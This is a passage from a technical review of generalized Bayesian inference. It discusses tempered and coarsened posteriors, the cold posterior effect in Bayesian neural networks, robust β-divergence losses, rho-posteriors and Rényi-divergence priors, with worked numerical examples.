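In their example, a laboratory experiment has two outcomes, like a coin toss, and the analyst wants to know whether the chance of heads is exactly 1/2. To tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the frequency, the analyst sets α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but recording errors produce 51 per cent heads in 100,000 tosses. If fair and biased coins have equal prior probability, the ordinary posterior gives the fair coin a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96 per cent.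 If 56 per cent of the tosses are heads, which is well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4 per cent.

Coarsening also helps with clustering. Miller and Dunson drew data from two lopsided groups and fitted a mixture of normal distributions with an unknown number of components. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior added more and more components to fit the lopsided shapes, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

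Coarsening suits small errors spread over much of the data, but it does little for the 95-and-5 sample. Suppose the bad points scatter around 10 with variance 1. The KL divergence from the observed mixture to the good distribution is then about 2.3, because each bad point is so improbable under the good distribution. Tolerating an error that large means setting α to 0.43, so the whole sample would count for less than half an observation. The posterior would have mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.84. It would include zero, but only because the data had barely changed the prior.

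There are also practical objections to the method. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that its posterior is wider than necessary if the model is better than expected. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, add that choosing the tolerance can require dozens of long simulations, that the method has no formal guarantee of correctness, and that it failed in some simple cases they tried.

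### Choosing the learning rate

Giving w a prior and learning it along with θ runs into the problem that SafeBayes was designed to avoid. Most alternatives set w to meet a chosen goal. Those that Jewson reviews include Holmes and Walker's method, which matches the information that an experiment should provide, and Lyddon and colleagues' method, which matches the spread of estimates across reweighted versions of the data. Syring and Martin adjust w until the posterior intervals have the right coverage in repeated samples.

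For the 95-and-5 sample, setting w to 1/5.7, or 0.175, makes the posterior standard deviation match the sandwich value, apart from the small effect of the prior. The posterior then has the right width for the population mean, but its mean is still 0.47.

With several parameters, a single w usually cannot correct every width. If one parameter's variance is right and another's is half what it should be, w = 0.5 corrects the second but makes the first twice what it should be. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, correct the posterior draws afterwards instead. They subtract a central estimate from each draw, multiply the difference by a matrix that gives the draws the sandwich covariance, and add the estimate back. They prove that in large samples the corrected posterior is the same for every w in a fixed range, so the analyst need not tune w to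 get the widths right. The posterior still centres on the parameter that minimises the loss, so the correction does not protect against a bad target.

An analyst can also use held-out data to choose the likelihood weight w. Lee and colleagues recommend scoring the held-out observations jointly if the goal is for the posterior to cover the KL-closest parameter, and one at a time if the goal is good prediction. They then compute a distribution over w instead of a single value.

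But held-out data contain the same errors as the rest, and scoring predictions on them can lead to odd choices of w. Suppose an analyst chooses w for the 95-and-5 sample by the expected log score of one new observation from the same mixture. The best value is w = 0, which discards the data. The model fixes the variance at 1, although the mixture's variance is 5.7, so only uncertainty about θ can widen the predictions.

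*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) reports a similar result from simulations with a linear model that left out an important regressor, which made its fixed noise variance too low. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the posterior predictive, gave values of w that fell roughly as 1/n. SafeBayes and cross-validation with squared error gave values that settled near a constant. Some methods, including a simple split into training and test data, gave an infinite w in a fixed share of the simulated data sets, which removes the prior's influence and all uncertainty about the slopes.

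### When w stops affecting predictions

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that tuning w does not improve prediction in large samples. If w stays between a positive lower limit and a finite upper one, the posterior predictive approaches the model's prediction at the maximum-likelihood estimate as n grows, regardless of the value of w.

This is because the posterior concentrates, with a width of order 1/√(nw). Once that width is small, the predictive distribution averages over parameters that make almost identical predictions. Even with n = 100, in the table for the 95-and-5 sample, lowering w from 4 to 0.25 increases the posterior standard deviation fourfold but changes the predictive standard deviation by less than 2 per cent.

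The theorem holds even if the model is false. It assumes that the posterior concentrates around one best parameter and that nearby parameters make similar predictions. It covers values of w that shrink with n, as long as nw grows without bound. Coarsening does not meet that condition, because it keeps nw below α. The values near 1/n selected with Bayesian cross-validation do not meet it either.

In small samples, w can still matter. McLatchie and colleagues give the example of a coin that shows no heads in its first few tosses. The maximum-likelihood estimate then gives heads a probability of zero, and any finite w predicts better. In their simulations of such a model, the choice of w still affected predictions in some data sets of 100 observations. The failures Grünwald and van Ommen observed also occurred before the posterior had concentrated, so the two sets of results are compatible.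 In response to the theorem, Lee and colleagues say that they work with a fixed training set, where w does affect predictions, and that the number of parameters grows with the data in some of their applications.

If the best parameter value in a false model gives badly calibrated predictions, the tempered posterior will too in a large sample, whatever weight w the likelihood has.

Ray and colleagues found how small w must be for the posterior mean to move away from the maximum-likelihood estimate. In an ordinary regression, the prior shifts the mean by an amount of order 1/(nw), while the estimate varies between samples by order 1/√n. The shift is therefore negligible if w is much larger than 1/√n and dominates if w is much smaller. They proved that the same threshold holds for a wide class of models, including false ones, and that it still holds when the analyst chooses w from the data.

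With 10,000 observations, the threshold is about 0.01. If the contaminated data still average 0.5, a learning rate of w = 0.01 shifts the posterior mean by 0.005, compared with a sampling standard deviation of 0.024. At w = 0.001, the shift is 0.045. A learning rate small enough to move the posterior mean noticeably therefore has to discard nearly all of the information in the data, and the prior determines where the mean moves.

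### Sharper posteriors in neural networks

Researchers working on neural networks found that the opposite adjustment helped. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the whole posterior to a power:

p_T(θ | y) ∝ [p(θ) p(y | θ)]^(1/T)

A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1. With a normal prior, this is the same as a tempered posterior with w = 1/T and the prior variance multiplied by T. In the 95-and-5 sample, T = 0.25 leaves the posterior mean at exactly 0.495 and halves the standard deviation. A network's predictions are not linear in its weights, so changing the posterior's width can change the predictions considerably.

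Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs and a text network on IMDB film reviews. They drew weights from the posterior with a sampler that follows the gradient of the log posterior and adds random noise in proportion to √T. The sampler is an ordinary training algorithm when it adds no noise and its refinements are switched off.

At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. On the photographs, accuracy and log score improved markedly once T fell below 1/10. At T = 10⁻⁴, which amounts to counting every photograph 10,000 times, the averaged predictions were better than the single network's. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

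This cold posterior effect had gone unnoticed in earlier work. Wenzel and colleagues list previous papers that used temperatures below 1 or underweighted the KL term, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

Wenzel and colleagues also generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that the model was correct. T = 1 gave the best predictions on these data, as theory requires. So the problem on real data must come from the prior, the likelihood or the computation.

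### What causes the cold posterior effect?

As one explanation, *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) argues that standard image collections contain only labels that several people agreed on. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for an image. The chance that five independent labellers all choose "cat" is 0.8⁵, so the probability of an agreed label enters the likelihood to the fifth power. The correct posterior for such data therefore has w = 5, and the extra weight corrects a likelihood that overstates the label noise.

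The argument is sound where the labelling worked this way, but it cannot explain the whole effect. A few labellers per image would justify a temperature of perhaps 1/5 or 1/10, not 10⁻⁴. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect. In *Priors Matter* (2025), lower temperatures were associated with better performance in agents that learned to play simple video games. These agents learn from their own experience, so they have no curated labels.

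Data augmentation, which adds cropped or flipped copies of the images, has better experimental support. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested the same kinds of network as Wenzel and colleagues, on the same photographs and film reviews. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more accurate sampler, and saw no cold posterior effect without augmentation. At T = 1, their Bayesian networks predicted better than networks trained in the ordinary way and averages of several separately trained networks.

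Augmentation makes the likelihood invalid because the altered copies are neither new independent observations nor repetitions of the old ones, so it is unclear how many observations an image and its copies should count as. According to Cheng and colleagues, Nabarro and colleagues derived a valid likelihood for augmented data in 2022, and the effect persisted. A wrong count therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, even for augmented images. Image augmentation also can't explain the result on film reviews. Approximation error may have contributed to that result, since the more accurate sampler did well on the reviews at T = 1.

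Cheng and colleagues' experiments support this. They left out augmentation, tried temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, and still found a pronounced effect with variational methods that treat the weights as independent. Results varied with the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained network. Cheng and colleagues cite Odgers and colleagues (2026), who showed that the independence assumption can make predictions too variable and that lowering the temperature compensates for this. In such cases a low temperature corrects the approximation, so the effect is little evidence of whether the model is false.

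Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the usual likelihood for classifiers misrepresents the label noise. With a normal likelihood, the analyst can lower the variance if the data are clean. The categorical likelihood has no such setting, but w can serve as one. They built a likelihood with an explicit noise parameter. This likelihood includes curated labels as a special case and also applies to clean data that nobody filtered.

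Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, object that accuracy in these studies kept improving as the temperature fell, even after the researchers had corrected the likelihood. They also fitted Laplace approximations around differently trained copies of the same network. At a fixed temperature, the copies differed in accuracy although the data and the likelihood were the same, so the best temperature must depend on something other than label noise. This is a good argument against noise as the only cause, but differences between the local approximations could produce the same result.

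"If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect", by Zhang and colleagues, connects the effect with underfitting. For an exact tempered posterior, raising w lowers the average training loss or leaves it unchanged, because the derivative of that average with respect to w is minus the variance of the loss under the posterior. If a better fit to the training data also means better predictions on new data, a higher w helps. This explains when sharpening works but not what causes the underfitting, which could be a prior that favours implausible networks or a likelihood that overstates the noise.

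Pitas and Arbel offer an explanation that doesn't assume the model is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights given the training data, but it doesn't guarantee a high score on a test set. PAC-Bayes bounds, which do limit the test error, contain their own temperature, and its best value need not be 1.

In their experiments on four image collections, the coldest posterior was almost always the most accurate, so averaging was no more accurate than using a single trained network. The posterior with the best log score was colder than, warmer than or the same as the Bayes posterior, depending on the collection. On all but one collection, improving the calibration of the probabilities reduced accuracy.

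All of these results come from Laplace approximations, which may put weight on networks that the exact posterior would exclude. Izmailov and colleagues succeeded at T = 1, which suggests that this matters and shows that the cold posterior effect is not inevitable in neural networks. The evidence is consistent with augmentation and crude approximation causing much of the effect, and clean labels adding to it.

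The prior's role in the cold posterior effect is less clear. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* reports that priors fitted to data seemed to reduce the effect in smaller networks and increase it in larger ones.

McLatchie and colleagues suggest that their theorem describes the same phenomenon more generally, but concede that Bayesian neural networks never meet its assumptions. The theorem may help explain why predictions stop changing once the temperature is low enough, since the posterior is then concentrated, but it doesn't explain why predictions are worse at T = 1.

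### Why the two fields turn w in opposite directions

A false likelihood can make each observation seem more or less informative than it is. For the normal model that assumes variance 1 when the data have variance σ², the learning rate w that corrects the posterior's width is 1/σ². This gives w = 0.25 when the data are noisier than the model assumes, with σ² = 4, and w = 4 when they are less noisy, with σ² = 0.25.

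Statisticians mostly worry about noisy data. Their data contain outliers, uneven noise and missing regressors, and a model with a few parameters soon becomes overconfident when fitted to them. Deep-learning researchers have mostly tested their methods on images whose labels were carefully cleaned and so contain little noise.

The two groups also judge success differently. Statisticians often want an interval that contains a parameter, so they count an interval that is too narrow as a failure even if its centre is right. Deep-learning researchers score predictions. In a small model with plenty of data, those scores hardly depend on w. In a large network, the posterior can remain wide, and averaging over it, or over a poor approximation to it, can make predictions too diffuse where a single set of weights would get them right. A low temperature prevents this but also removes most of the expressed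 uncertainty.

Benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing w when some of the data may be bad. A temperature that suits clean labels also multiplies the influence of every wrong label. In the 95-and-5 sample, raising w from 1 to 4 leaves the mean in the same wrong place but halves the posterior standard deviation, so the right answer is ten standard deviations away instead of five.

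## How far do robust loss functions limit the damage from bad data?

Changing the learning rate does not change the influence of bad points relative to good ones. To reduce that influence, the loss must give less weight to observations that fit the model poorly. Knoblauch and colleagues build such losses by replacing the KL divergence between the data and the model with a different divergence. This does not require changing the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior.

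### Weighting each observation by its own probability

The most convenient replacement is the β-divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998. For a data distribution g, a model density p and a number β above 1, it is

D_β(g ‖ p) = ∫ { p(z)^β / β − g(z) p(z)^(β−1) / (β−1) + g(z)^β / [β(β−1)] } dz

As β falls to 1, this becomes the KL divergence. (Some authors subtract 1 from β, so that the KL divergence corresponds to 0. The values below do not.)

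The last term contains no parameters, so the analyst can drop it. The middle term is an average over g, which the sample average estimates. What remains is a loss for each observation:

ℓ_β(θ, y) = −p(y | θ)^(β−1) / (β−1) + (1/β) ∫ p(z | θ)^β dz

Differentiating with respect to θ gives

∇ℓ_β(θ, y) = −p(y | θ)^(β−1) ∇log p(y | θ) + ∫ p(z | θ)^β ∇log p(z | θ) dz

The first term is the gradient of the log score, weighted by the model's probability for the observation raised to the power β−1. An observation with a probability near zero under the model therefore has almost no influence on the fit. The integral does not depend on y. If the model is correct, the integral makes the average gradient zero at the true parameter, so the loss still targets that parameter.

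The γ-divergence leads to a close relative, which divides by a power of the integral instead of adding it:

ℓ_γ(θ, y) = −[γ/(γ−1)] p(y | θ)^(γ−1) / (∫ p(z | θ)^γ dz)^((γ−1)/γ)

If θ only shifts the distribution, the integral is the same for every θ, so the two losses have the same minimiser when γ = β. Their minimisers can differ when the spread is also unknown, though the losses generally behave very similarly.

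### How far a bad point can move the estimate

The influence function measures how much a single observation affects an estimate. Suppose a small share ε of the data moves to the point y. The influence function at y is the resulting change in the estimate divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. For an estimate that minimises an average loss, the influence function is minus the gradient of the loss at y, divided by the loss's average curvature.

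For a normal model with variance 1 and good data centred at 0, a point at y has influence y under the log score, so its influence grows without limit as y increases. With β = 1.25, its influence is 1.40 y exp(−y²/8), which peaks at 1.70 when y = 2 and then falls towards zero. In general, the peak is 1/√(β−1) standard deviations from the centre.

The table gives the parameter that minimises the total loss for the sample with 95 good points and five bad ones, with the bad points at various positions. We assume the good points follow the standard normal distribution exactly.

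| Position of the five bad points | Estimate under the log score | Estimate with β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.000003 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

The robust loss removes practically all of the damage from bad points at 10 or beyond, and about a tenth of the damage from those at 2. Bad points at 1 do slightly more harm than under the log score, because the robust loss also gives less weight to good points in the tails, which leaves more of the total weight near the centre.

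More data doesn't reduce the damage from points at 2. If 5 per cent of observations are at 2 however large the sample grows, the estimate stays near 0.09 while the posterior narrows around it. At 10,000 observations, the right answer is more than six posterior standard deviations from the estimate.

No setting of β does much better. The worst placement of the five points does the least damage at β = 1.5, where it shifts the estimate by 0.08. Huber proved in 1964 that the sample median has the smallest worst-case shift of any reasonable estimate of a normal distribution's centre. Five bad points in 100 can still move the median by 0.07, so corruption that resembles good data does some harm under any loss.

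An influence function describes the effect of small amounts of contamination, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of larger ones. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026) cites Lindsay's 1994 work on estimators that share an influence function but differ strikingly in robustness. The usual global measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the sample mean, it approaches zero as the sample grows.

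For neural networks that predict a number, Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, proved that training with a β loss has an asymptotic breakdown point of 50 per cent, the highest possible, for every β above 1 and up to 2. Their result assumes that the good data come from the network being fitted, and it covers most contaminating distributions of practical interest. They also point out that absolute error, a popular robust alternative to squared error, has a breakdown point of zero in regression if the inputs can be extreme. Absolute error limits the effect of an extreme output, but an extreme input can still give one observation enormous leverage.

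An analyst could instead keep Bayes' rule and use a likelihood with heavier tails. Under a Student's t model with 5 degrees of freedom and scale 1, the five points at 10 move the estimate by about 0.04, much less than 0.5 but much more than under the β loss. Jewson cites regressions in which outliers still affected the fit because even Student's t tails were too light. Using heavier tails also means modelling the outliers along with the rest of the data, which widens the predictions for everything else.

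### Losses that compare whole samples

Other robust losses don't need a formula for the likelihood. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares observations with draws from the model by means of a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two points:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the model, and y and y′ are observations. If k has an upper limit, so does the effect of any one observation. The method only requires simulating from the model, so it suits scientific simulators with intractable likelihoods.

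In the normal example, minimising the MMD with the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) gives the same estimate as the β loss with β = 1.5. Choosing the kernel is therefore like choosing β, and bad points that resemble good data do as much harm as they do under the β loss.

The kernel Stein discrepancy uses the slope of the model's log density with respect to the data. This slope doesn't depend on the density's normalising constant, so the method can fit models whose constant can't be computed. It averages products of slopes over pairs of observations, weighted by a kernel, and adds correction terms that make the average zero if the model is right. Under a normal model, the slope grows without limit as an observation moves away from the mean, so the loss is robust only if the kernel shrinks for extreme observations.

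Both discrepancies involve sums over pairs of observations, so the computation they require grows with the square of the sample size. A set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs. Black-box GVI adds up separate losses for a few observations at a time, so it cannot use these discrepancies unchanged. Knoblauch and colleagues therefore consider the β and γ losses much more attractive for large problems.

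Weighted score matching compares the slopes of the model's and the data's log densities one observation at a time, rather than in pairs, and multiplies each difference by a weight that falls with distance from an expected value. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses this loss both to update beliefs and to choose the next measurement, since bad data can distort both. In one simulation, the task was to locate two hidden sources from the strength of their signals. When some readings were corrupted, the standard Bayesian method kept measuring in the wrong places and failed to locate the sources, whereas the robust method found both.

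### Telling an outlier from a change

*Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018) tested the β loss on the well-log data set, which records the nuclear response of rock during the drilling of a well. The readings jump when the drill enters a new layer, but isolated extreme readings also occur within layers. A changepoint detector has to tell the two apart as the data arrive, and it can easily mistake an outlier for a new layer.

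The standard Bayesian detector keeps a posterior over the run length, the number of readings since the last change. It compares how probable each new reading is under the current layer's model and under the broad prior for a new layer. An extreme reading is improbable under both, but far more so under the current layer's model, so one outlier can make a change seem nearly certain.

On the well-log data, the standard detector's most probable run length dropped to zero 145 times, and more than 90 per cent of the changes declared on that basis were false. A more careful rule, which looks for the most probable division of the whole series, still labelled eight outliers as changes, so over 40 per cent of its changes were false. With β losses for both the run length and the parameters of each layer, the detector mislabelled no outliers under either rule, and its squared prediction error was 10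 per cent lower. It needed more computation, but less than half a second per reading.

Student's t noise would not have solved this problem, because it makes an outlier more probable under both the current layer's model and the prior for a new layer, and the detector depends on the ratio between the two. Knoblauch and colleagues proved that with the β loss, under mild conditions on the prior and the predictive variance, a single observation can never make a change more probable than no change. The detector therefore cannot recognise a real change from its first reading alone.

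The false discovery rates depend on knowing which jumps are real. For the well-log data, an earlier robust method gives some independent support, since its divisions matched the robust detector's. The evidence is weaker in a second experiment, on air pollution at 29 stations in London. The robust detector found one change, when the city introduced its congestion charge in 2003. Knoblauch and colleagues counted over 90 per cent of the standard detector's changes as false, but some of those could have been smaller real changes.

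### Small changes to the model

The data and the model can disagree because of outliers, or because the analyst chose a convenient likelihood over an almost identical one. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2023), in *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference*, asked whether such a choice can change the conclusions.

Jewson and colleagues compared a normal model with a Student's t model with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled so that the quartiles matched. The total variation distance between the two models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, is about 0.04, and their densities look almost the same when plotted. They then drew 1,000 observations, 90 per cent from a standard normal distribution and 10 per cent from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. Under Bayes' rule, the two models gave substantially different predictions. Under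 the robust loss with β = 1.22, their predictions were nearly identical, and both described the 90 per cent drawn from the standard normal.

The models differ in their tails, where the log score magnifies small differences in probability. If an event has probability one in a million under one model and one in a billion under the other, the difference is invisible on a plot, but the log scores differ by 6.9. To guarantee that Bayes' rule is stable, Jewson and colleagues had to assume that the two log densities are close everywhere, which would require an analyst to know the probabilities of very rare events accurately. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the example shows that the instability does occur.

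For the β loss, closeness in total variation is enough. Suppose each distribution in one model is within ε of some distribution in the other, and vice versa. For β above 1 and up to 2, the posterior predictives of the two models then differ in their β-divergence from the truth by at most

ε M^(β−1) (3β−2) / [β(β−1)]

plus terms that vanish as the data grow. Here M is an upper limit on all the densities involved. If M is 0.4, roughly the peak of a standard normal density, the factor multiplying ε is 4.5 at β = 1.25 and 21 at β = 1.05. It goes to infinity as β approaches 1. A similar theorem covers small changes to the data distribution instead of the model, and includes ε-contamination.

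The bound measures stability with the β-divergence, which gives little weight to the tails, so two predictive distributions can satisfy it and still assign different probabilities to rare events. Jewson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no universal measure of stability. Stability is also not valuable for its own sake. They point out that the bound is smallest when β goes to infinity, where the posterior equals the prior and the analyst learns nothing from the data.

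Their experiments on real data suggest that moderate values of β avoid this. One compared four similar models of the probability that a sample is a tumour, using 62 tissue samples, 40 of them from colon tumours. Under the β loss, the models' predictions were almost always at least as close together as the models had been before the data were used, while under Bayes' rule they more often moved apart. In data on the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, adding a fourth component to a mixture of three normal distributions changed the predictive distribution by 0.12 in total variation under Bayes' rule and by 0.06 with β = 1.25. The β loss made little difference when going from two components to three, which changed the predictive distribution by 0.27 under Bayes' rule and 0.26 under the β loss.

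### Why the measure of closeness matters

If the KL divergence between two distributions is small, their total variation distance must be small too, but the reverse is not true. Replacing 5 per cent of the good data with anything changes the distribution by at most 0.05 in total variation. The KL divergence from the contaminated distribution to the good one has no upper limit. It rises from about 2.3 when the bad points are around 10 to about 25,000 when they are around 1,000, and it is infinite if they fall where the good distribution has zero probability.

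A guarantee therefore covers gross outliers if it holds for all data within a small total variation distance of the model, but not if it holds only for data within a small KL divergence. This is also why coarsening helped so little with the 95-and-5 sample.

*Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) describes an extreme case due to Lucien Birgé. The model is a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ. Each of the n observations is actually uniform between 0 and 0.1 with probability 1 − 2/n, and otherwise lies between 0.1 and 0.9. However large the sample, only about two observations exceed 0.1, so θ = 0.1 describes the data almost perfectly. But θ = 0.1 gives those observations zero probability, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is instead the largest observation, which is usually far above 0.1.

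The rho-posterior, which Baraud and Birgé proposed in 2020, comes with guarantees in Hellinger distance. The squared Hellinger distance, ½∫(√p − √q)², lies between 0 and 1 and never exceeds the total variation distance. The method compares each parameter θ with rivals θ′. If r is the ratio p(y | θ′)/p(y | θ), the observation y contributes

ψ(r) = (√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

in favour of the rival. This behaves like a quarter of the log likelihood ratio when r is close to 1, but it always stays between −1 and 1.

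Suppose the five bad points are at 1,000, and we compare θ = 0 with θ = 50. The log score strongly favors 50. Under ψ, each good point adds almost 1 to the total for 0, and each bad point adds 1 to the total for 50, so 0 wins by about 95 to 5. Limiting each point's influence helps less when the candidates are close together. If the bad points are at 10, θ = 0.5 still beats θ = 0, by 4.2 to 2.9.

Baraud and Birgé's method was impractical to compute because it requires a search for the strongest rival to every parameter value. Khribch and Alquier replaced the strongest rival with a weighted average over rivals that favours the strong ones. They proved that, with high probability, the average squared Hellinger distance between the truth and the model under the resulting posterior is at most 104 times the smallest such distance that any parameter achieves, plus terms of order log(n)/n. The bound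 requires the n observations to be independent and the prior to put enough mass near the best parameter. A similar bound holds for GVI-style approximations if the chosen family contains a distribution that is accurate and close enough to the prior.

The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be of much use for typical samples. If 5 per cent of the data are far away, the smallest squared Hellinger distance is about 0.025. Multiplying this by the theorem's constant of 104 gives 2.6, but a squared Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only when less than about 2 per cent of the data are far away and the sample is large.

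Khribch and Alquier compute the posterior using one normal distribution over parameters and another over rivals. An algorithm adjusts the first to lower an objective and the second to raise it. For a class of models whose log densities have a bounded gradient in θ, they proved that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help. But the error bound is for the best solution, and a stationary point may not be the best. A normal model with unknown mean violates the gradient condition unless the data are bounded.

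The method still did well in simulations. In a regression with 200 observations, raising the share of extreme noise from 0 to 10 per cent increased the average squared error of ordinary Bayes from near zero to over 2. The new posterior's error rose from 0.07 to 0.14. When predicting house prices and the ages of abalone after training on corrupted labels, the method did about as well as Huber regression, a much simpler classical method. All of these tests used gross outliers, which are the easiest kind of bad data to resist.

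### What robustness costs

If the model is correct, a robust loss wastes some of the information in the data. The next table shows how much information each value of β wastes when estimating a normal mean with known variance, and how well it protects against five bad points in 100.

| β | Distance at which influence peaks | Shift from five points at 10 | Largest possible shift | Extra data needed if the model is right |
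|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log score) | No peak | 0.50 | Unlimited | None |
| 1.05 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.000003 | 0.09 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.08 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.09 | 54% |

Setting β = 1.05 removes nine tenths of the damage from points at 10, and loses only as much precision as discarding 0.3 per cent of the data would. Knoblauch and colleagues found that β values between 1.01 and 1.1 work well on a wide range of problems if the data are standardised first.

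The more quantities are measured together, the more extra data a robust loss needs to match the log score, because the density of all observations, even ordinary ones, becomes small. Estimating a normal mean in 29 dimensions with β = 1.25 takes 88 per cent more data than with the log score. In the changepoint experiments, Knoblauch and colleagues therefore started with β = 1.05 for the single well-log series and 1.005 for the 29 pollution stations.

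The best β depends on how much of the data is bad and where the bad points lie, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Some methods choose β by minimising an estimate of the error in the parameters or in the predictions. Others place the peak of the influence function at a chosen distance. Methods that use the data have to evaluate β on a sample that may itself be contaminated. To limit this problem in the changepoint experiments, Knoblauch and colleagues scored predictions with a bounded loss.

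The exact value of β may not matter much. In their comparison of normal and Student's t models, Jewson and colleagues obtained almost identical results for every β they tried from 1.2 upwards. Roy and colleagues studied a broad class of divergences that includes the β and γ families. They proved that once the analyst fixes the breakdown point and two other settings of the divergence, the choice that minimises the worst-case variance in large samples doesn't depend on the model or the kind of contamination. The analyst still has to decide how much contamination to guard against.

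A robust loss also changes the width of the posterior. In the sample with five points at 10, the posterior standard deviation with β = 1.25 is 0.136, but the estimate varies between samples by only about 0.106. A learning rate of 1.65 corrects the excess width. As with the absolute loss, the width also depends on the units of the data. Changing from metres to centimetres makes the posterior 1.8 times as wide unless the analyst recalibrates the learning rate.

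Calibration cannot determine whether the five points at 10 are errors. If they are real members of the population, the robust loss gives a precise but wrong estimate of the population mean.

A robust loss favours the part of the data that the model fits best, which is usually but not always the majority. Suppose 52 good points follow a standard normal distribution and 48 bad points all equal 10. With β = 1.25, the total loss is lower for an estimated mean of 10 than for 0, because the bad points are identical while the good ones are spread out. The robust estimate is then 10, which is further from the good data than the ordinary average of 4.8.

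## Can a different divergence protect against a badly chosen prior?

A robust loss limits the influence of bad observations but not of a bad prior. In the Rule of Three, the divergence D controls how strongly the prior affects the posterior. An analyst who distrusts the prior can therefore change D without changing the loss or the target it defines.

### What the usual prior assumes about a network

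*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019), an earlier version of their paper on the Rule of Three, argues that independent standard normal priors contradict what researchers know about neural networks. Such a prior has a single peak, where every weight is zero, but a network has many equally good settings of its weights. Renumbering the hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged, so a good setting for a layer of 50 different units has 50! equivalent versions, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. The prior also treats the weights as independent, although the best values in one layer depend strongly on the values in the layer before.

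Both contradictions are less damaging than they sound. The prior gives all the renumbered versions the same probability, and with hundreds of weights, almost none of the prior's mass lies near its peak. Independent priors also allow the weights to be dependent in the posterior, because the likelihood can create the dependence.

A more practical problem is that a prior on the weights can imply implausible predictions. Take a network with 13 standardised inputs, one output and a hidden layer of 50 rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If every weight has a standard normal prior, the network's output at a typical input has a standard deviation of about 19 across draws from the prior. If the analyst has scaled the outcomes to a standard deviation of 1, the prior strongly favours functions whose outputs are much larger in magnitude than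 the observed outcomes.

There are often too few data to correct a badly chosen prior. The network above has 751 weights, but the Boston housing data have only 506 observations, so the prior largely determines the values of many weights.

### The claim for Rényi's divergence

Knoblauch and colleagues replace the KL divergence from the prior with Rényi's α-divergence:

D_α(q ‖ p) = 1/[α(α − 1)] · log ∫ q(θ)^α p(θ)^(1−α) dθ

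Here p is the prior and α is a positive number other than 1. The divergence becomes KL(q ‖ p) as α approaches 1 and KL(p ‖ q) as α approaches 0. Rényi's original version lacks the α in the denominator, so the same α can give a stronger or weaker penalty in other papers.

Knoblauch and colleagues claim that using a Rényi divergence with α between 0 and 1 makes the posterior wider and less sensitive to a bad prior than in standard variational inference. Multiplying the KL divergence by a constant cannot achieve both. A constant above 1 widens the posterior but pulls it towards the prior, while a constant below 1 weakens the pull but narrows the posterior. In one simulation, they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to 50 observations. With a bad prior, standard variational inference gave poor uncertainty estimates, while the Rényi version gave sensible results with both good and bad priors.

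Other researchers acted on this claim in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* (2022), which uses α = 0.5 to limit the harm from a standard normal prior in networks that classify a diabetic eye disease.

### Testing the claim on one parameter

Suppose the prior is N(0, 1) and the posterior is N(m, s²). The part of each penalty that depends on the posterior mean is

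KL: m²/2

Rényi: m² / (2[α + (1 − α)s²])

If s = 0.1, the Rényi penalty on the mean is 0.99m² for α = 0.5 and 0.25m² for α = 2, compared with 0.5m² for the KL divergence. Lowering α therefore strengthens the pull towards the prior when the posterior is narrow, which is the opposite of the claim. The effect reverses only when the posterior is wider than the prior (s > 1). With s = 3 and α = 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.1m², a fifth of the KL penalty.

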